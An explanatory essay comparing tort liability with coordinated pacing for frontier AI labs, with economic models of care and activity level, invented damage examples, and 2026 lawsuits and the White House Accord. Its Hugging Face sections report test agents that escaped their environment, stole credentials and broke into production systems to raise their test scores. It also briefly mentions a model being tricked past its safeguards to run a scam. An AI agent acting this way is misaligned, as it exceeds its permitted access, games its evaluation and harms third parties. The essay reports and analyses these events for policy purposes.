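# Liability or Coordinated Pacing: How Frontier AI Labs Could Be Made to Bear the Cost of Harm

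## The two proposals and the harms they address

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general AI models. Each lab decides how much to test a model, how tightly to guard it and how soon to start on the next one. When such a decision goes badly, people who had no part in it suffer much of the harm. American debate in 2026 has focused on two remedies. The first is liability, in which courts make labs pay for the harm they cause, so that carelessness becomes expensive. The second is coordinated pacing, in which labs or governments agree to limit how fast anyone develops more capable models.

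### Externalities and the law of harm

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on someone other than the person whose decision caused it. For example, a haulage firm that skips brake inspections saves money, while the cyclist one of its lorries eventually hits bears the injury. If the firm has to compensate the cyclist, it internalises the cost, which means it bears the cost itself and so takes it into account when deciding whether to inspect the brakes.

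This year's major AI case follows the same pattern. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) recount in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that OpenAI had chosen to run the test with some safeguards off, and Hugging Face had to deal with the intrusion. Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* (2026), sees the last 25 years of Big Tech as a long series of externalities that nobody properly accounted for.

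Hugging Face is an easy victim to compensate, though, because it can count its costs and sue. The harms that worry people most are of another kind. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists cyberattacks, biological weapons and the loss of human control over a model. The worst of these could cost more than any lab is worth, or leave nobody to bring a claim. Estimates of how likely that is differ enormously. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, or worse, at something like 40%, a number he calls very approximate. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, described the mood as "a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, and said that companies can manage the risks.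 This gap probably explains much of the disagreement over remedies, since a damages claim will seem adequate to someone who expects hacked servers but not to someone who expects extinction.

Tort law makes the haulage firm pay. It lets a person who suffers a wrong sue whoever caused it for compensation, even if the two have no contract. Most tort claims rest on negligence, which means the firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. A firm that skipped inspections would pay, but one that inspected on schedule and had a freak brake failure would not. Under strict liability both firms would pay, because the claimant has to show only that the firm caused the harm.

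The choice between negligence and strict liability affects how fast labs develop AI as well as how safely. Economists distinguish care (how safely someone does something) from activity level (how much or how fast they do it), which includes the pace of AI development. In a negligence case against a haulage firm, for example, a court examines how the firm maintained its lorries but seldom whether it ran too many. Under strict liability, the firm pays for the harm it causes even if it took care, so every extra journey adds to its expected costs.

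Product liability is the branch of tort law that covers people who make or sell defective goods. It is not quite the same as strict liability, though people in the 2026 debate often treat the two as synonyms. American courts hold a maker strictly liable for manufacturing defects, but for a bad design or a missing warning many states use a test much closer to negligence. Such claims can extend to software. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for negligently designing addictive features and awarded one young woman $6 million, 70% of it from Meta, according to *March 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Both companies said they would appeal.

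### From the July letter to the White House Accord

Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. A pause is the extreme case, in which capabilities stop advancing altogether. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* defines a pacing agreement as coordinated commitments among frontier labs to slow capability development until safety research catches up.

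In July 2026, lab employees and some outsiders signed an open letter about pacing frontier AI development. As thezvi stresses, they asked for the ability to slow development later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed, envisioned a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still well above today's. Samuel Hammond, another policy writer, argued for acting together because the leading companies are close to automating their own research, say they are unprepared for what follows, and feel locked in a prisoner's dilemma in which each would prefer that all of them slow down but none wants to do so alone. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of three labs to demand an outright pause, which the signatories had not requested.

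On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed outside evaluators inside the labs, coordination among companies and democratic governments, and talks with China. Because antitrust law bars competitors from agreeing to restrict output, he asked for a waiver that would let rival labs discuss joint limits on pace, as Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, a hostile piece in The American Conservative, quotes him as calling regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method of pacing, because it reaches "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

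Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours, though less fully than the headlines suggested. Altman agreed on the need for pacing and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, while Musk replied in three words. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* counts neither response as full support for the plan. Trump refused, arguing that whoever wins AI wins. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development.

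What Washington produced was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, a single page that Trump signed with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces most of the wording. Each company agrees to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking other systems
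- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes what doesn't
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company acts on them

The companies also agree to meet and work out common standards, and they say it may eventually make sense to write the steps into law. The Accord is voluntary, with no penalty for a company that breaks it and no limit on the speed of development. It also does not name a common auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

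The accord might still matter in court. Negligence depends on whether a defendant took reasonable care, and judges and juries often consider what an industry has said it will do when they decide what was reasonable. In *White House AI Accord Could Reshape Reasonable Care*, Schildkraut (2026) raises the possibility that courts will use the accord this way. If they do, plaintiffs would have evidence against a lab that signed it and then skipped the outside audit.

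### What a shared calendar could mean

In September TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* observed that pacing "can mean almost anything until somebody attaches a calendar to it". By then, no company backing Amodei's proposal had publicly named a forthcoming model it would delay, and no one had said whether slowing down meant an extra week of safety tests or six months between major generations.

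A shared calendar is a pacing rule in dates or minimum intervals that several labs follow. It could apply at four different moments:

- before training, as a date before which no lab starts its next large training run
- after training, as a waiting period before a lab may use the new model to help build its successor
- before release, as a minimum number of weeks for testing
- between generations, as a minimum gap from one major release to the next

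A lab could comply with the last two and hardly slow down, since it could withhold its best model from the public and still use it in research. Hammond suspects that new models will stay private by default if development speeds up enough. The waiting period addresses this directly, and its effect depends on how fast the labs are moving. Hammond expects full automation of AI research to produce in a day or less the kind of capability jump that used to take three to six months. A 60-day wait would leave room for a jump every three to six months but not for one every day.

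Some pacing rules set conditions instead of dates. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested that labs devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety, or document an argument that a model is safe before going further. A lab could proceed as soon as it met such a condition.

The one real change since September came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027. The company will wait longer if its security and alignment work isn't ready, while small-scale research continues, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before letting a new frontier model help with research on more capable successors. Amodei wants Congress to require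 every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes him calling the six weeks "very substantial", given that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. That seems fair as a measure of what Anthropic is risking, but it is weaker as evidence of pacing across the industry. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents his company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic also released two new frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in the same month. Google, whose AI chief had endorsed pacing, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. One lab has named a model and a date, but a shared schedule needs at least one rival to keep to it too.

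### Who prefers liability, and why

People who say they favour liability may mean that it is useful, because the threat of damages makes labs behave better than they otherwise would, that it is sufficient, so nothing else is necessary, or that it is better than pacing. One of these claims can be true while another is false. Liability might improve a lab's security and still be insufficient for a disaster too large for anyone to pay for. Even then, it might be better than a pacing agreement that nobody could verify.

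Sacks comes closest to answering yes three times. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes at length his X post from the day after Amodei's essay. He told Amodei and Altman to go ahead, because Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier and can slow down without an antitrust exemption or an approval process that "supersedes product liability". He added that they have selfish reasons to do it, since they face massive product-liability exposure if their products enable a truly damaging cyberattack, and customers already punish models that behave unpredictably. In August he had attacked the idea of a federal regulator as "a DMV for AI", after the American vehicle-licensing offices, and predicted queues of models waiting for approval and a handicap against China, as Fortune (2026) reported. Sacks therefore accepts slower development as a private business decision but objects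 to a common rule. His case depends on the exposure being massive, which he asserts without argument. It also depends on the two leaders being able to slow down without fear of each other, which is doubtful because two competitors are enough for a race.

Like Sacks, Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025, starts from existing law. He treats it as a reason for the government to do little more, but she wants state and federal enforcers to use it immediately, against individual executives as well as companies. She argues that product liability, tort, consumer protection and criminal law all apply to AI companies now, and several judges have let early lawsuits against them go forward. As a warning about self-regulation, she cites Meta, which began its own governance initiatives around 2018 and, as later jury trials revealed, was concealing evidence that its products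 harmed children. She doesn't think enforcement is enough, and says Congress should also consider mandatory testing, truly independent supervision and breaking up the largest AI companies.

Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, puts more weight on private lawsuits and investors. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she argues that liability stops a dangerous product before anyone builds it. A company that wants to sell shares must disclose its material risks, so it drops a product if it expects a ruinous liability to drive investors away. She would strengthen private parties' right to sue and the protection of whistleblowers, add new safety laws, and leave enforcement spread among the states so that the industry couldn't escape it by capturing one regulator. She thinks agreements between labs would undermine all this because a cartel could shelter its members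 from the pressure of liability.

The investor step looks weak. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November after repeatedly warning investors that it would have to balance safety against commercial interests, and its shares rose 5% on the day of Amodei's second essay, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Investors bought the shares despite the warning, but it was much milder than the one Teachout imagines, and a single listing can't settle the matter.

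In *Liability for AI Harms*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Touro University law professor Gabriel Weil argues that liability law may be the best tool available for shaping AI developers' decisions. He wants tort law changed to fit that role and placed at the centre of AI policy. His position is a strong answer to the first question but only a comparative answer to the third, since the best single tool could still be insufficient.

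Amodei's November proposals would keep liability under the negligence standard, so a company that complies with every AI regulation would still answer for harm it caused by failing to take due care. He would also let states set stricter rules than the federal ones in many areas. Both points partly answer the complaint, from Sacks and Teachout alike, that the labs want regulation in place of ordinary law. Congress may soon consider both regulation and liability. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and their planned bills include independent tests of leading models against safety standards and rules on when AI companies are liable for harm, according to a Reuters report that Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) relays.

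## How expected damages change a lab's care and speed

A lab deciding how long to test a model doesn't know whether anyone will sue over it. It can only compare what it saves by testing less with the damages it might owe, weighted by how likely they are. Economists have modelled this calculation since the early 1970s. The standard version comes largely from Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School, who set it out in a 1980 article and a 1987 book.

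### Care and activity in the accident model

Take an accident that only the injurer can prevent. Let *x* be what the injurer spends on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident at that level of care, and *h* the size of the harm. More care makes an accident less likely, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The total cost to society is the care plus the expected harm:

*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*

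The spending that minimizes this sum is *x*\*. An extra dollar of care prevents more than a dollar of expected harm when spending is below *x*\*, and less than a dollar when spending is above it.

With no liability, an injurer who cares only about money bears only the cost of care, so it spends nothing on care. Under strict liability it also pays *h* whenever an accident happens. Its expected cost is then *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, the same as society's, so it chooses *x*\*.

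Negligence also leads an injurer to spend *x*\* on care, but for a different reason. Suppose courts set reasonable care at exactly *x*\*. An injurer that spends this much owes nothing if an accident happens, so it has no reason to spend more. If it spends less, it has to pay for any accident, and its expected cost is at least *x*\* + *p*(*x*\*)*h*, which is more than the *x*\* it would spend by taking reasonable care. Both rules therefore produce efficient care, a result that Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, credits to a 1973 paper by Brown.

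A court needs much more information under negligence than under strict liability, though. Under strict liability it only has to measure the harm, while under negligence it must also work out what *x*\* was and what the defendant did. It also can't include in the negligence standard any precaution it can't observe, such as Shavell's example of how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. At a lab, the equivalent might be how hard staff look for odd behaviour that no standard test covers.

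Strict liability and negligence give different results once the injurer also chooses how much of the activity to do. Let *z* be the number of times it acts and *b*(*z*) its benefit. Each act costs *x* in care and creates *p*(*x*)*h* in expected harm, so the net gain to society is *b*(*z*) − *z*(*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*). The injurer should stop when the benefit of one more act has fallen to *x*\* + *p*(*x*\*)*h*, and under strict liability it does. Under negligence, it takes reasonable care and owes nothing, so it continues until the benefit has fallen to *x*\*, ignoring the expected harm *p*(*x*\*)*h* that remains despite that care.

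Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, gives the example of a careful motorist who doesn't have to pay for accidents and so goes for a drive on a whim, even though every trip puts pedestrians at some risk. Taxi drivers who don't pay for the accidents that happen despite their care charge too little, so they carry too many passengers and cause too many accidents. An AI lab that didn't pay for the harm its model caused despite the lab's care would also charge too little for a subscription.

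The choice between negligence and strict liability matters more when *p*(*x*\*)*h*, the expected harm that remains after an operator takes reasonable care, is large. If careful operators hardly ever hurt anyone, negligence works nearly as well as strict liability. For frontier AI, the choice matters more if a model remains dangerous after the lab has taken every reasonable precaution.

The model also assumes that victims can't protect themselves. This seems about right for an engineered pandemic but less so for a cyberattack, since a hospital can patch its software. When both injurers and victims affect the risk, Shavell proves that no liability rule based on the harm and on how careful each side was can give both the right incentives. Strict liability is the better choice if restraining injurers' activity matters more than restraining victims'. That is probably true here, because the injurers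 would be a handful of labs and the potential victims are nearly everyone.

### Why a negligence court rarely examines pace

In practice, care is whatever a court examines when it decides whether a defendant behaved reasonably, and activity level is the rest of the defendant's conduct. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants tort law at the centre of AI policy, expects pace to count as activity level, like the number of lorries a haulage firm runs. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), he predicts that courts will ask whether an AI company used well-established safety practices, not whether it was reasonable to build such a system given how little anyone knew about making it safe.

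In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil describes a developer that does all the usual fine-tuning, evaluations and red-teaming (attacking its own model to find weaknesses) before releasing a model. Someone then tricks the model into ignoring its safeguards and uses it to run a massive internet scam. Weil thinks the developer would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

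Negligence liability may slow a lab's release when a recognised test exists. If the test takes three weeks and the lab releases its model after two, a plaintiff can call the missing week a failure of care without asking whether the model should exist. If courts start to treat the outside audits in the White House Accord as part of reasonable care, a lab will have to allow time for those too. But negligence law can't easily make a lab wait when the science isn't ready and no recognised test exists yet, which is unfortunately the delay that people who want pacing care about most.

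Uncertainty about the standard of care might also slow labs down. Shavell shows that when courts sometimes misjudge how careful a defendant was, the defendant may take more than reasonable care as a safety margin. But this works only if courts' mistakes are fairly small. If verdicts are close to random, extra care gives little protection, and with so few precedents on general-purpose AI, near-random verdicts seem at least as likely as small mistakes.

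### An invented example: one month's delay

The figures in this example are invented. A lab has finished a model and run every standard test, and could release it today. Waiting a month to fix weaknesses would cost the lab $200m, including the value of its lead over rivals, and would cut the chance of a $50bn harm to outsiders from 3% to 2%. The delay would therefore prevent $500m of expected harm (1% of $50bn) at a cost of $200m. Assume that the lab cares only about money and could pay $50bn.

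| Rule | Expected damages the lab saves by waiting | Does it wait? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No liability | $0 | No |
| Negligence, if courts don't examine the delay | $0 | No |
| Strict liability, and the lab always pays | $500m | Yes |
| Strict liability, with a 30% chance that a court holds the lab liable | $150m | No |

The last row is probably the most realistic of the strict liability cases, because injurers often escape liability. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a victim whose bank login is stolen by a criminal using an AI system. She may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company made it. Other victims can't afford to sue or can't prove the connection. With a 30% chance of having to pay, the lab values the month at 0.3 × $500m = $150m, which is $50m less than it costs, so it releases the model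 today.

The break-even point is a 40% chance of liability, so raising the chance from 5% to 30% would not change the lab's decision, but raising it from 30% to 45% would. Real labs can also wait a day or a week instead of a month, so their response would be more gradual.

Negligence can do better than strict liability at the same 30% if courts treat the month as part of reasonable care. A lab that waits then owes nothing, while one that doesn't faces expected damages of 0.3 × 3% × $50bn = $450m for the whole 3% risk, so the lab waits. This advantage disappears if the plaintiff must also show that the extra month would have prevented the accident. The lab would then be liable only for the one percentage point of risk that the month removes, and waiting would again save it only $150m.

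The delay still leaves a 2% chance of the harm, or $1bn in expected damages. Outsiders bear that cost under negligence, but under strict liability the lab bears it and will scrap the release if the model is worth less to it than $1bn.

Weil says that liability would begin to hold back AI development only once expected damages rival the benefits. That may be true of whether a lab releases a model, but not of when. A model worth $20bn to the lab is worth releasing despite $1.5bn in expected damages, but the lab should still wait a month if that would reduce expected damages by more than the delay costs. Strict liability could therefore slow a lab long before it threatened any project's profits.

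### Should the law treat frontier AI like dynamite?

American courts already impose strict liability for activities they consider abnormally dangerous, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, writes that courts generally require the activity to be uncommon and to be very dangerous even when people take reasonable care. Weil argues that frontier AI qualifies because developers are creating powerful systems they don't understand, and following best practice may not make those systems safe.

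Frontier development passes the second test fairly easily, since only a few firms do it. Shavell thinks courts should drop that test anyway. But van der Merwe and colleagues point out that courts also consider an activity's value to society and hesitate to add activities to the list. Courts also tend not to apply the rule to the maker of a dangerous object once it has left the maker's control. A lab that runs its model on its own servers has a weaker claim to that exception than one that publishes its model for anyone to download.

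A legislature could settle the question. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, released a model bill in July 2026 that would add strict liability for frontier developers while leaving negligence and product liability claims in place. According to the institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026), the new rule would apply only to catastrophic harm. That restriction should make the bill easier to pass, but it confines strict liability to cases where a lab is least likely to have enough money to pay.

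Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that strict liability may make a lab too cautious for society's good, because the lab bears all the harm it causes while much of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose that the month's delay also costs the public $400m in benefits that arrive late. Waiting then costs society $600m in total, more than the $500m of harm it prevents, so the lab ought to release now. But under strict liability the lab compares the $500m of harm with only its own $200m cost of delay, and waits.

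Weil answers this objection in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) by proposing to subsidise the benefits directly and still charge for the harms. In the example, paying the lab the $400m for releasing on time would produce the right decision. Excusing the lab from liability would also make it release now, but would remove its reason to take cheap precautions that don't delay the release. Weil's proposal seems right in principle. In practice, someone would have to estimate the public benefit of an earlier release, and the government's existing subsidies weren't designed to do that. Without a good estimate, the objection still partly holds, particularly for models used in medicine or basic research, where the lab might collect only a small part of the value.

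The other objection is that labs rarely cause harm alone. A criminal chooses to misuse the model, and another company may have modified it or connected it to a bank's systems. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that misuse by a third party usually frees the defendant from liability only if it was unforeseeable. Labs can hardly claim that, since they publish warnings about misuse. But some courts have shielded gun makers from liability for misuse that the makers could foresee.

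Shavell shows that when injurers act independently under strict liability and split the damages, each takes too little care, because preventing harm saves it only its own share. If a court always assigned our lab half of the $50bn, waiting the month would save it $250m and it would wait. If its share were a third, waiting would save it about $167m and it wouldn't. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that frontier labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies which host or deploy models may deserve a share when their choices contribute. That division sounds fair, but a court that adopts it should keep the lab's share large to preserve its incentive to take care.

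A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design avoids the split in some cases. It makes the developer liable when an AI system does something that would be a tort if a human did it, as long as neither the user nor any company that modified the system intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The rule doesn't cover deliberate attacks, because the attacker intended the harm.

### Multiplying damages when labs may escape

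If the lab in the example has only a 30% chance of paying, a court can restore its incentive by making it pay more when it loses. Polinsky and Shavell (*Punitive Damages*, 1998) argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, if and only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. If *q* is the probability that an injurer has to pay, the right total award is *h*/*q*, because the injurer then expects to pay *q* × *h*/*q* = *h*.

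With *q* at 0.3, the multiplier is 1/0.3, or about 3.33. After a $50bn harm, the lab would owe about $167bn, of which $117bn would be punitive. Waiting a month would then reduce its expected damages by 0.3 × 1% × $167bn, or about $500m, so the lab would wait.

On this theory, damages rise with the chance that the harm goes undetected, not with how badly the defendant behaved. Shavell would multiply damages for a firm that dumps toxic waste at night, but not for an injurer whose harm is easy to notice. By the same reasoning, a lab whose agents broke into another company and left a clear trail would face a small multiplier or none, while AI-assisted fraud that victims rarely trace would call for a large one.

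American courts, however, normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which Weil thinks plaintiffs could seldom prove in AI cases. In *Penalizing Punitive Damages*, Calandrillo (2010) also criticises the Supreme Court for a test that caps punitive damages at ten times compensation. The cap wouldn't affect the example, where punitive damages are about 2.3 times compensation, but it would if the chance of liability fell below roughly 9%. A lab is also less likely to be able to pay $167bn than $50bn.

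A multiplier can also overshoot. *Deterrence and Damages* (Craswell 1999) points out that a fixed multiplier is right only if the chance of punishment stays the same however the defendant behaves. Usually it doesn't, because careless defendants lose more often. Suppose our lab has a 30% chance of liability if it releases today, but only 20% if it waits. Its expected damages are $450m without the delay and 0.2 × 2% × $50bn = $200m with it. Waiting saves $250m, so the lab waits even without a multiplier. If a court multiplied every award by 3.33 anyway, waiting would save the lab about $833m, and it would accept a delay costing $800m to prevent $500m of harm.

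A court could fix this by calculating the multiplier separately for each defendant, but it would then have to use 3.33 for the lab that rushed and 5 for the lab that waited. A jury seems unlikely to punish the more careful lab more heavily. Craswell notes that few if any legal systems adjust multipliers case by case, and he thinks the traditional multiplier is clearly best in only a fairly small set of cases.

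### The lab's own estimate of the risk

All these calculations use the lab's beliefs about the risk, which may be wrong. Weil sees it as an advantage of liability that society doesn't have to agree in advance on how dangerous AI is, because damages follow from injuries that actually happen. Legislators can therefore leave that question open, but the lab still has to estimate the risk before anything has happened. If its leaders believe that the month would cut the chance of disaster by only 0.2 percentage points, and so save $100m in expected damages, they will release today, even under strict liability with certain payment.

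Van der Merwe and colleagues compare the result to a winner's curse, in which the companies most eager to deploy are those that judge their own models safest, even if that judgment is irrational. Weil favours compulsory insurance, which would add an insurer that has its own money at stake and may judge the model less safe than the company does.

Negligence liability can make the problem worse, because a lab that investigates a danger creates a record that plaintiffs may use against it. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest strict liability for certain risks as one remedy, since a lab that must pay regardless of fault gains less from not knowing about a danger. Ramakrishnan, a co-author, has since become more pessimistic about tort law. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) calls liability inadequate and in some respects "actively perverse", given how heavily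 society relies on the labs to discover the risks. He wants government institutions or credibly neutral experts to have the power to investigate.

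## What the law would make a frontier lab pay now

Nobody can yet check the invented 30% chance of liability against real verdicts, because hardly any case about a general-purpose AI model has reached one. Khan is right, though, that existing law already applies to labs. Anyone who foreseeably puts other people at risk has a duty to take reasonable care, so a victim can sue a lab without waiting for an AI statute. Winning is harder and depends heavily on the kind of harm the victim suffered.

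### What a claimant has to prove

In a negligence case the claimant must establish four things:

- duty: the lab owed the claimant reasonable care
- breach: the lab failed to take that care
- causation: the failure led to the harm, in a way the lab could have foreseen
- recoverable loss: the law compensates people for that kind of harm

When a model injures someone or damages property, the claimant can usually show that the lab owed them a duty of care, though courts recognise only limited duties to avoid emotional or reputational harm. To prove breach, a claimant can point to an industry safety practice that the lab ignored. But the lab holds most of the evidence about which tests it ran or skipped, which is one reason supporters of liability also want disclosure rules.

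Causation is probably the hardest of the four when a chatbot's user has come to harm. A man who dies by suicide after months of conversation with a model may have been ill long before he opened it. John Wihbey, a professor of media and technology at Northeastern University, doubts that plaintiffs will win a run of blockbuster cases of the kind that produced the 1998 tobacco settlement. It is "not that easy" to prove how a particular technology harmed a particular person, he says in Homeland Security News Wire's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Held Liable in Cases of Death?*

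Causation is even harder to prove when someone else commits a crime. Survivors and victims' families have sued OpenAI over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman or helped him plan. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he intended and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October it added that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

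The argument that ChatGPT isn't a product would defeat only the product liability claims, because negligence law doesn't require a product. Losing those claims would still matter a lot, because they let the plaintiff attack the design of the model, and some states come close to strict liability for a dangerous design. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found that courts had mostly declined to treat software as a product unless it came inside a physical object. Since then a federal judge in Florida has let a product claim proceed in Garcia v. Character Technologies, a case about a teenager's death, because the allegations concerned specific design features of the chatbot. In a set of California cases, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The Florida ruling came from a trial court and doesn't bind the judge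 in California.

Contracts protect labs mainly from their own customers. Terms of service for AI models typically disclaim warranties and cap damages at roughly what the customer has paid, so a business that loses money when a model fails can usually recover no more than that. The cap doesn't bind people who never agreed to the terms, and courts are reluctant to let a seller disclaim responsibility for injuries that a defective product causes.

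Strangers face a different obstacle because negligence law mostly doesn't compensate purely economic loss, meaning lost money without injury or property damage. After a gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015 drove thousands of residents from their homes, local businesses lost their customers and sued the gas company. The California Supreme Court ruled against them in 2019 because their losses were purely economic.

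This rule could greatly reduce what a lab has to pay for a cyberattack. In an example with invented figures, a lab's carelessness lets an AI agent wreck the computers at a port. The port spends $10m on repairs, and thousands of firms lose a total of $1bn in sales while their goods sit on the dock. The port can sue for its repairs and perhaps for its own lost trade. The other firms probably can't recover anything, so the lab would expect to pay for only about 1% of the harm, even if it were certain to lose in court and had plenty of money.

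### The Hugging Face incident as a test case

According to the legal complaint described in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026), about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the July attack on Hugging Face to get data that would improve their test scores. OpenAI had left off classifiers meant to stop high-risk cyber activity. The agents allegedly stole credentials and reached parts of Hugging Face's production systems (ABC News, *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

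Two years earlier, van der Merwe and colleagues had imagined a very similar case. Researchers testing a model's abilities ask it to write a computer worm, which escapes from the test environment and damages millions of machines. They thought the company might well be liable for careless development.

On that reasoning, Hugging Face has a fairly good negligence claim. A lab that deliberately tests its models' ability to hack can foresee that an attack might escape the test. Running the test without the usual safeguards, behind a barrier that didn't hold, looks like a breach of duty. OpenAI could answer that it had to switch the safeguards off to measure what the models could do, and that its barrier met the standards of the time. Causation is unusually clear, because OpenAI has said that its models broke in. The claim is weakest on losses, because a court might class the money Hugging Face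 spent on investigating the break-in and securing the servers as purely economic loss.

Computer-crime statutes avoid that problem. Both California and federal law let the owner of a hacked system recover the cost of responding to an intrusion. But the California law requires proof that the defendant acted knowingly and the federal one requires proof of intent, and both are much harder to prove than carelessness.

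Product liability hardly fits the incident, because OpenAI was running the models in its own tests. Sacks relies on the labs facing massive product liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack, but this attack didn't involve a product that anyone had bought. Product liability fits just as poorly when a lab causes harm with any model it keeps to itself, including by using it to build the next one. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities would fit better, because its classic case is a dangerous thing escaping from its keeper's premises. No court seems to have applied it to AI yet.

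| Possible claimant | Possible claim | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | Negligence | Its losses may be purely economic |
| Hugging Face | Computer-crime statutes | Proving that OpenAI acted knowingly or with intent |
| Hugging Face's users | Negligence | Showing any loss, and one that isn't purely economic |
| State or federal officials | Computer-crime or unfair-practices law | Deciding to bring a case, and often proving intent |
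| An advocacy group | California's Unfair Competition Law | Showing that the group itself lost money or property |

The only one of these claimants known to have sued over the hack is Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit advocacy group, which filed a case in San Francisco on 29 September. It appears to be the first public case that tries to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems, according to a CNBC report that Constantin cites. Hugging Face is not a party. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, responded to the hack in July by calling for open, collaborative safety work, which suggests he was not preparing to sue.

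LASST argues that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime statute and so committed an unlawful business practice under the state's Unfair Competition Law. The group says it can sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. A 2023 California Supreme Court ruling supports that argument, because it accepted diverted staff time as a sufficient loss for a medical association suing an insurer. LASST wants only an order barring OpenAI from accessing computers without authorisation and from unfair practices that threaten serious public harm. It isn't seeking damages, which the Unfair Competition Law doesn't give private claimants.

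Under a California law that took effect in January 2026, a defendant who developed or used an AI can't defend itself by arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). The law doesn't establish that anyone at OpenAI acted knowingly, so LASST also alleges that employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness" (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Proving this seems to be the hardest part of its case. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit, and the court doesn't appear to have ruled yet.

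Suppose instead that Hugging Face sued for negligence and won everything it asked for. Even this might not make a lab much more careful. Say (again, the figures are invented) that Hugging Face's costs were $5m, that isolating the tests properly would have cost OpenAI $30m, and that the same lapses also carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $50bn attack. The expected harm from the larger attack is $50m, so the isolation was worth the $30m. But a lab that considered only the judgment would find it cheaper to pay the $5m.

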